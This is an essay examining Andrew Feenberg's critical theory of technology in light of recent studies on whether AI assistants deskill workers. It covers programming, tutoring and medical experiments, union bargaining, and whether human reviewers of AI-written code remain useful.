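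Feenberg calls such conferencing a perfect illustration of Hirschhorn's and Zuboff's argument that work is turning into communication and learning. It does illustrate this, but the participants were computer professionals at a firm that already favored horizontal ties, and nothing in his account indicates that they gained any say over the company's decisions. Employees at the drug company Zuboff studied also took to conferencing, formed close relationships with people they had never met and stopped duplicating each other's work. But their conversations left a written record that gave managers a new view of the organization, employees took every remark a manager typed as policy or an order, and the network did not survive.

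The French Minitel system is better evidence that users can change a technology. In the early 1980s the national telephone company distributed six million terminals so that citizens could look up information. Its engineers gave messages between people a low priority, and the hardware and software made them awkward to send. Hackers opened the network to these messages, and conversation soon became one of its central uses.

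### AI before and after the revision

Feenberg finds the same ambivalence in artificial intelligence. He mostly discusses the AI of the 1980s, especially expert systems, which apply written rules to facts supplied by the user. He grants that these programs were useful, for instance in analyzing medical laboratory tests, and he saw no reason for progress to slow soon. But he objects to the wider idea that the human mind is a computer, because people who believe it will find it natural to replace workers with machines.

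Feenberg turns to the computer scientist Terry Winograd and his coauthor Fernando Flores for an alternative. Drawing on Heidegger, they argued that expert systems treat knowledge as a stock of facts, whereas people pick out facts against a background of practical activity that they never fully spell out. Someone driving a nail pays no attention to the hammer until its head comes loose, and only then sees it as an object with properties to examine. No designer can list all such properties in advance. Winograd and Flores therefore advised designers to look for the points where a user's activity is likely to break down and to help the user cope there. Feenberg notes that this closely resembles Hirschhorn's advice to factory engineers.

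On this view, a computer is a medium people use to communicate and coordinate their actions. An expert system, like a word processor, has no intelligence of its own but lets a person act effectively in one area. A doctor who consults such a program still makes the decision, and a hospital that uses it to replace the doctor has misunderstood its purpose.

Part of this case depended on the technology of the time. Feenberg knew about neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, and he believed human thought was more like them than like an ordinary computer program. But in the 2002 edition, whose preface is dated December 2000, he wrote that they had made "far less progress than promised a decade ago". That was a fair judgment in 2000, but it is badly out of date now that the leading AI systems are neural networks. The objection that nobody can write down all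 the rules does not apply to a system that learns without them, but designers can still choose between building a program to assist a doctor and building one to replace her.

Feenberg also explains the appeal of replacing workers by what he calls the myth of automatism. He borrows the idea from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who thought that people admire automatic devices as symbols of technical perfection, even when automation makes them more complicated and fragile. In this view, machines improve by becoming more flexible and responsive to instructions. Feenberg sees the same fantasy in managers' dreams of a factory without troublesome workers. One of his examples of a useless gadget is the remote control that locks a car, but few drivers would now give it up, so it can be hard to tell a fantasy from a convenience. He is more convincing when he cites Norbert Wiener, a founder of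 cybernetics, who warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn deserves little trust, and that one that can learn may make decisions people find unacceptable.

Feenberg extends the contrast to online teaching. In 1981 he helped design what he calls the first online educational program, at the Western Behavioral Sciences Institute in California. Executives discussed their courses in writing, on computers with 48 kilobytes of memory, and the school grew to more than 150 students in twenty-six countries. By the late 1990s, others wanted to automate teaching. The consultants Coopers & Lybrand suggested that twenty-five packaged courses could handle 80 percent of enrollment in core undergraduate subjects. Feenberg preferred software that helps a teacher lead a written discussion among about twenty students, with packaged material replacing only the lecture and the textbook. He admits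 that this is "labor intensive and will probably not cut costs very much", so he has to persuade universities that what students learn this way is worth the cost of keeping skilled teachers.

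## Does AI lower workers' skill, and does design decide?

Feenberg has said little about AI since his book *Technosystem* (2017), and most of it in interviews. He returned to automated teaching in Schmidt-Gleim, Pérez López and Feenberg's *On Technology, Capitalism, Art and Imagination* (2019), complaining that every ten or fifteen years people promise that a new technology will transform education, from radio and television to the internet. He traced these promises to an "ideology of deskilling" that Andrew Ure, an early champion of the factory system, set out in 1835. He thought this ideology had since spread far beyond factories.

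Feenberg's one direct answer about AI dates from March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. He told Mutchinick (2020), in *Tecnologia, ragione ed esperienza*, that he was extremely skeptical of the excitement about AI. He feared that people would give up their own initiative and leave things to imperfect computer systems, not that AI would overtake human intelligence. His example was again teaching, and he said that people in power find the savings and managerial control such systems offer irresistible. His warning covers only machines that do a job badly.

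*Questioning Algorithms* (Feenberg 2022) dealt more directly with work. Feenberg argued that deskilling began as an industrial strategy and has become a way of organizing offices in business and government, with algorithms playing an especially important part. He called deskilling a technical code, but said that automatic operation, like the wheel or the gear, can also serve democratic systems. A year later, in an interview in *International Politics*, McCarthy and Feenberg did not discuss AI, though Feenberg remarked in passing that technology developed for capitalist firms has a bias toward profit, which can include "harmful notions about control over the labour force".

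Feenberg offers a theory that might apply to AI, but no evidence about how AI affects skill. Others have begun to collect that evidence. To test his theory, they need to separate the effect of an AI system's design from the effects of having AI at all and of how each person chooses to use it.

### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a software library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience. All of them had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and instructions to work as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the concepts. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group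 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result went against his employer's commercial interest.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six patterns of use. People who had the AI write everything finished fastest but averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Those who kept relying on it to fix errors averaged 24 percent. But people who let it write the code and then worked to understand it averaged 86 percent, well above the group without AI.

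The gap between 50 and 67 percent is good evidence about the effect of having the assistant, because participants were assigned to it at random. The six patterns are much weaker evidence about the effect of how people used it. Participants chose their own pattern, and curious people may learn more whatever tools they have. There were also only about 26 people, or roughly four per pattern. Since everyone in the AI group had the same assistant, the experiment did not test whether its design matters. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, but *(Im)Paired Programming (2026)* reports a similar trade-off, with higher productivity but poorer understanding, among people using coding agents, which do more of the work themselves.

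*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)* describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. Cheaper help led people to ask for it more often, so whoever sets up a system can affect how much people rely on it by choosing the price. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, but participants decided for themselves whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more.

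Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested design more directly, with high-school students practicing mathematics. According to Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) in *Designing Against Deskilling*, students with unrestricted ChatGPT did better in practice but worse on a later exam than students who had practiced without AI. Guardrails that steered the assistant toward hints instead of full solutions prevented this loss. Students with and without the guardrails all had AI, so the difference between those two groups is an effect of design.

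But a tutor that withholds answers is not much use to an employee with a deadline, so Maier and colleagues left the answers available and tried to influence how often people asked for them. They had 704 people practice nine problems with fractions and then take a six-question test without AI. The assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the solution. Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. Others could earn points for effort, with ten for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance but only one if the AI had supplied it.

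| Group | People | Practice answers requested from AI | Practice score | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer. It also raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about half, but this estimate is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.98 to 2.33, includes 1, which would mean no effect. The points had no clear effect on either outcome. Even with feedback, people did about as well on the test as those who had never had AI, so the design at best preserved what they would have learned without it.

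There was also little damage to prevent, since the group with AI did only slightly worse than the group without it, and the difference could easily be chance. Maier and colleagues suspect the difference was small because people had to ask for a full solution, and fewer than 40 percent of the group with AI ever did. If they are right, a default setting prevented much of the damage. Feenberg's theory treats small design decisions like this as important, but the explanation rests on comparing different experiments, not on a test of the default itself.

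### Evidence from workplaces

Studies of people at work mostly measure exposure to AI. In the best-known study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after their clinics introduced AI that helps to spot growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4 percent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* gives this result and the objections to it.

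That would be an alarming loss of skill if AI caused it, but the study included only nineteen doctors, and the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with doctors getting worse at spotting them. Because all the clinics had introduced AI assistance, the study could not show whether a different design would have protected the doctors' skill.

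Workers who produce more with AI haven't necessarily become more skilled. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) in which customer-support workers who used an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues on average. In call centers, consulting and several other kinds of work, less experienced people tend to gain the most. But Shen and Tamkin also cite research by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an exoskeleton and found that consultants without technical training could do data science with it but not once it was taken away.

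These consultants were not deskilled in the usual sense, because they lost nothing they had known. Feenberg would probably still see a problem, since they could do the work only with a tool someone else controlled. Their employer may be in a similar position if it rents the AI from another company, a situation Feenberg's account of managers and workers does not really allow for.

Skilled people may be better at using AI without slowing their own improvement. *When the Scaffold Stays On (2026)* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to the teams for two elite competitions. The study's explanation is that qualifying for such events selects people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. This finding is about how people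 use AI, so it doesn't show whether better design could help everyone else do the same.

Researchers may not soon find out whether AI lowers workers' skill, or whether its design decides this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while company records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what anyone has learned. The strongest evidence that design matters therefore comes from students and online volunteers. They could usually decide how much help to ask for, whereas an employee may have to use the AI the employer buys, at the pace the employer sets.

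### Who chooses the design?

Some employers want to prevent deskilling. About half of the business leaders in a Boston Consulting Group survey said they already saw it, according to *Managing the Human Fallback (2026)*, and more than 60 percent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. Shell requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before they turn to AI, a work rule it can apply without any special machine. Such managers are consistent with Feenberg's theory, which doesn't require managers to want ignorant workers, but they show that control isn't always the deciding consideration.

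Jason Resnikoff, a labor historian at the University of Groningen and former union organizer, is much less hopeful. In *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, published in New Labor Forum, he argues that employers use AI, or just talk of AI, to turn good jobs into bad ones. He thinks Braverman was right about the tendency to break up skilled work, and that digital technology has sped it up. American employers computerized their offices in the second half of the twentieth century hoping to cut clerical payrolls, but they ended up with more clerks, many of them women punching cards for low pay. Resnikoff considers the new systems poor workers but "very effective bosses", because employers can use them to track people almost anywhere.

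In one of Resnikoff's striking examples of hidden labor, Amazon advertised shops where customers could walk out without paying at a till, while workers in India watched the footage and drew up the bills. But past false claims about automation cannot show that current ones are false. Resnikoff expected studios to use chatbots to divide up screenwriting, since chatbots could not replace the writers outright. He also called AI "not a revolutionary technology", which is hard to maintain about programming in late 2026. His argument that employers choose how to use the machines does not depend on the machines working badly.

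The Writers Guild of America tried to influence that choice during its 2023 strike. It set out to reject language models completely and demanded a ban on studios imposing AI on writers. According to New Labor Forum, the AI terms the guild won protect only credits and pay. A studio could honor such terms by paying a writer properly to polish an AI-generated script, even though the writer would have lost the most skilled part of the job.

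Older American unions often made similar bargains. The West Coast dockworkers' union gave up jobs in exchange for generous retirement benefits. The meatpackers' union accepted power tools in return for better benefits and transfer rights, and members who lost their jobs were advised to retrain. Its president later said that the retraining had prepared people to be "unemployed at a higher level of skill". Preserving skill is not enough if workers have no say in whether or how a firm uses it.

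The writer Cory Doctorow told Democracy Now!, in *How to Think About AI*, that when workers drive automation, they usually want to make the product better. Feenberg hopes for something similar, but Doctorow's remark is not evidence, and workers can want other things from automation, such as less work. Feenberg expects the public to intervene mostly after a technology is introduced, through protests, lawsuits and boycotts, because people rarely have an opinion about it until it affects them. That may be too late to save a skill passed on through practice, since the people who could teach it will eventually retire.

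### What if the machine stops needing help?

Hirschhorn and Zuboff argued that keeping workers skilled serves employers' own interests, because somebody has to handle the failures nobody planned for. Programming is now the strongest challenge to this argument. *Managing the Human Fallback* reports that AI writes, and engineers approve, about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025. A person still reviews the code and is responsible for it.

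Reviewing can be second-order work, but it doesn't always take that much skill. An engineer who sees that a program will fail in circumstances nobody mentioned is managing novelty, as Hirschhorn described. One who glances at a change, sees that it passed the tests and approves it is closer to the machine-tool operator whom designers expected to load and unload parts. Feenberg's remarks from 2022 include both possibilities. He describes an automated capitalist factory where a few workers are left with "nothing more than supervision and maintenance" and, following Marx, a socialist one where workers tend the machines with scientific knowledge.

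Good reviewers need the abilities that people seem to lose when they hand work over to AI. Anthropic expects people to still need these abilities to spot mistakes, steer the AI and oversee it when the stakes are high. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users fell behind particularly in debugging, which is how a reviewer finds out why code fails. Today's senior engineers learned by writing code themselves, but their successors may not. There may also be fewer successors, since *Vibe Coding (2026)* reports that computer science enrollment at four-year American programs fell by 8.1 percent in the 2025–26 academic year.

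A firm could pay to keep its engineers in practice, but the return falls as failures become rarer, as it does with training factory operators to fix stoppages. Engineers can also leave. In an invented example, keeping one engineer in practice costs 20,000 a year in slower work, and each AI failure that only a practiced engineer would catch costs 100,000. The firm breaks even if one such failure occurs every five years. If there is an even chance that the engineer will have left for a competitor before the failure happens, the firm breaks even only if one occurs every two and a half years. *Managing the Human Fallback* uses a formal model to analyze this problem, in which AI improves and workers can change jobs. It observes that human skill is most valuable at the limits of what AI can do, which firms encounter less and less often.

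The firm's calculation leaves out harm to other people. In MIT Sloan's *What 2 MIT experts are thinking about AI and work*, the economist David Autor gives the example of airline pilots, whose loss of skill matters because we want them to be able to fly by hand. A regulator could require practice that an airline would rather not pay for. But such practice only helps while the human is a useful backup. If an AI system became better than any human reviewer at diagnosing unexpected failures, requiring a person's approval would slow the work and might introduce mistakes.

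Feenberg's claim that machines can build on workers' skill without losing efficiency would then be false for that kind of work. Engineers could still design a system around a skilled person, but it would produce less or produce it more slowly. His account of power would hold up better, though the result would be bad for workers. Their margin of maneuver has depended on gaps in management's plans, and an AI that fills those gaps leaves them less discretion and less to bargain with. Managers would gain operational autonomy without the breakdowns it used to cause.

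Feenberg could best reply that skill and control at work are worth having for their own sake, even if they reduce output somewhat. He has grounds for this, since he told McCarthy that his position rests on human fulfillment, democracy and human rights, and that he had never felt the need for an absolute foundation beneath them. He also pointed to food safety rules, which make companies meet standards they had neglected in pursuit of profit. A society could regulate stupefying work in the same way, but it would have to decide who pays and persuade people who might prefer shorter hours or cheaper goods.

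Skill and control could also conflict. Employees who ran their own firm might vote to let AI do nearly everything and go home at noon, and Feenberg could hardly call that undemocratic. He would presumably answer that they would soon be unable to vote sensibly on how the firm was run, because they would need to understand production to govern it, even if AI did most of the work. In his description of automation controlled from below, "a wide distribution of intellectual skills" is essential because the whole work group takes part in decisions about technology.

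In such a world, that is a better argument for skill than efficiency would be, but it doesn't show that people must acquire the skill by doing the work themselves. The programmers who scored highest in Shen and Tamkin's quiz had let the AI write the code and studied it afterward. There were only a few of them, and they had years of experience writing code by hand.
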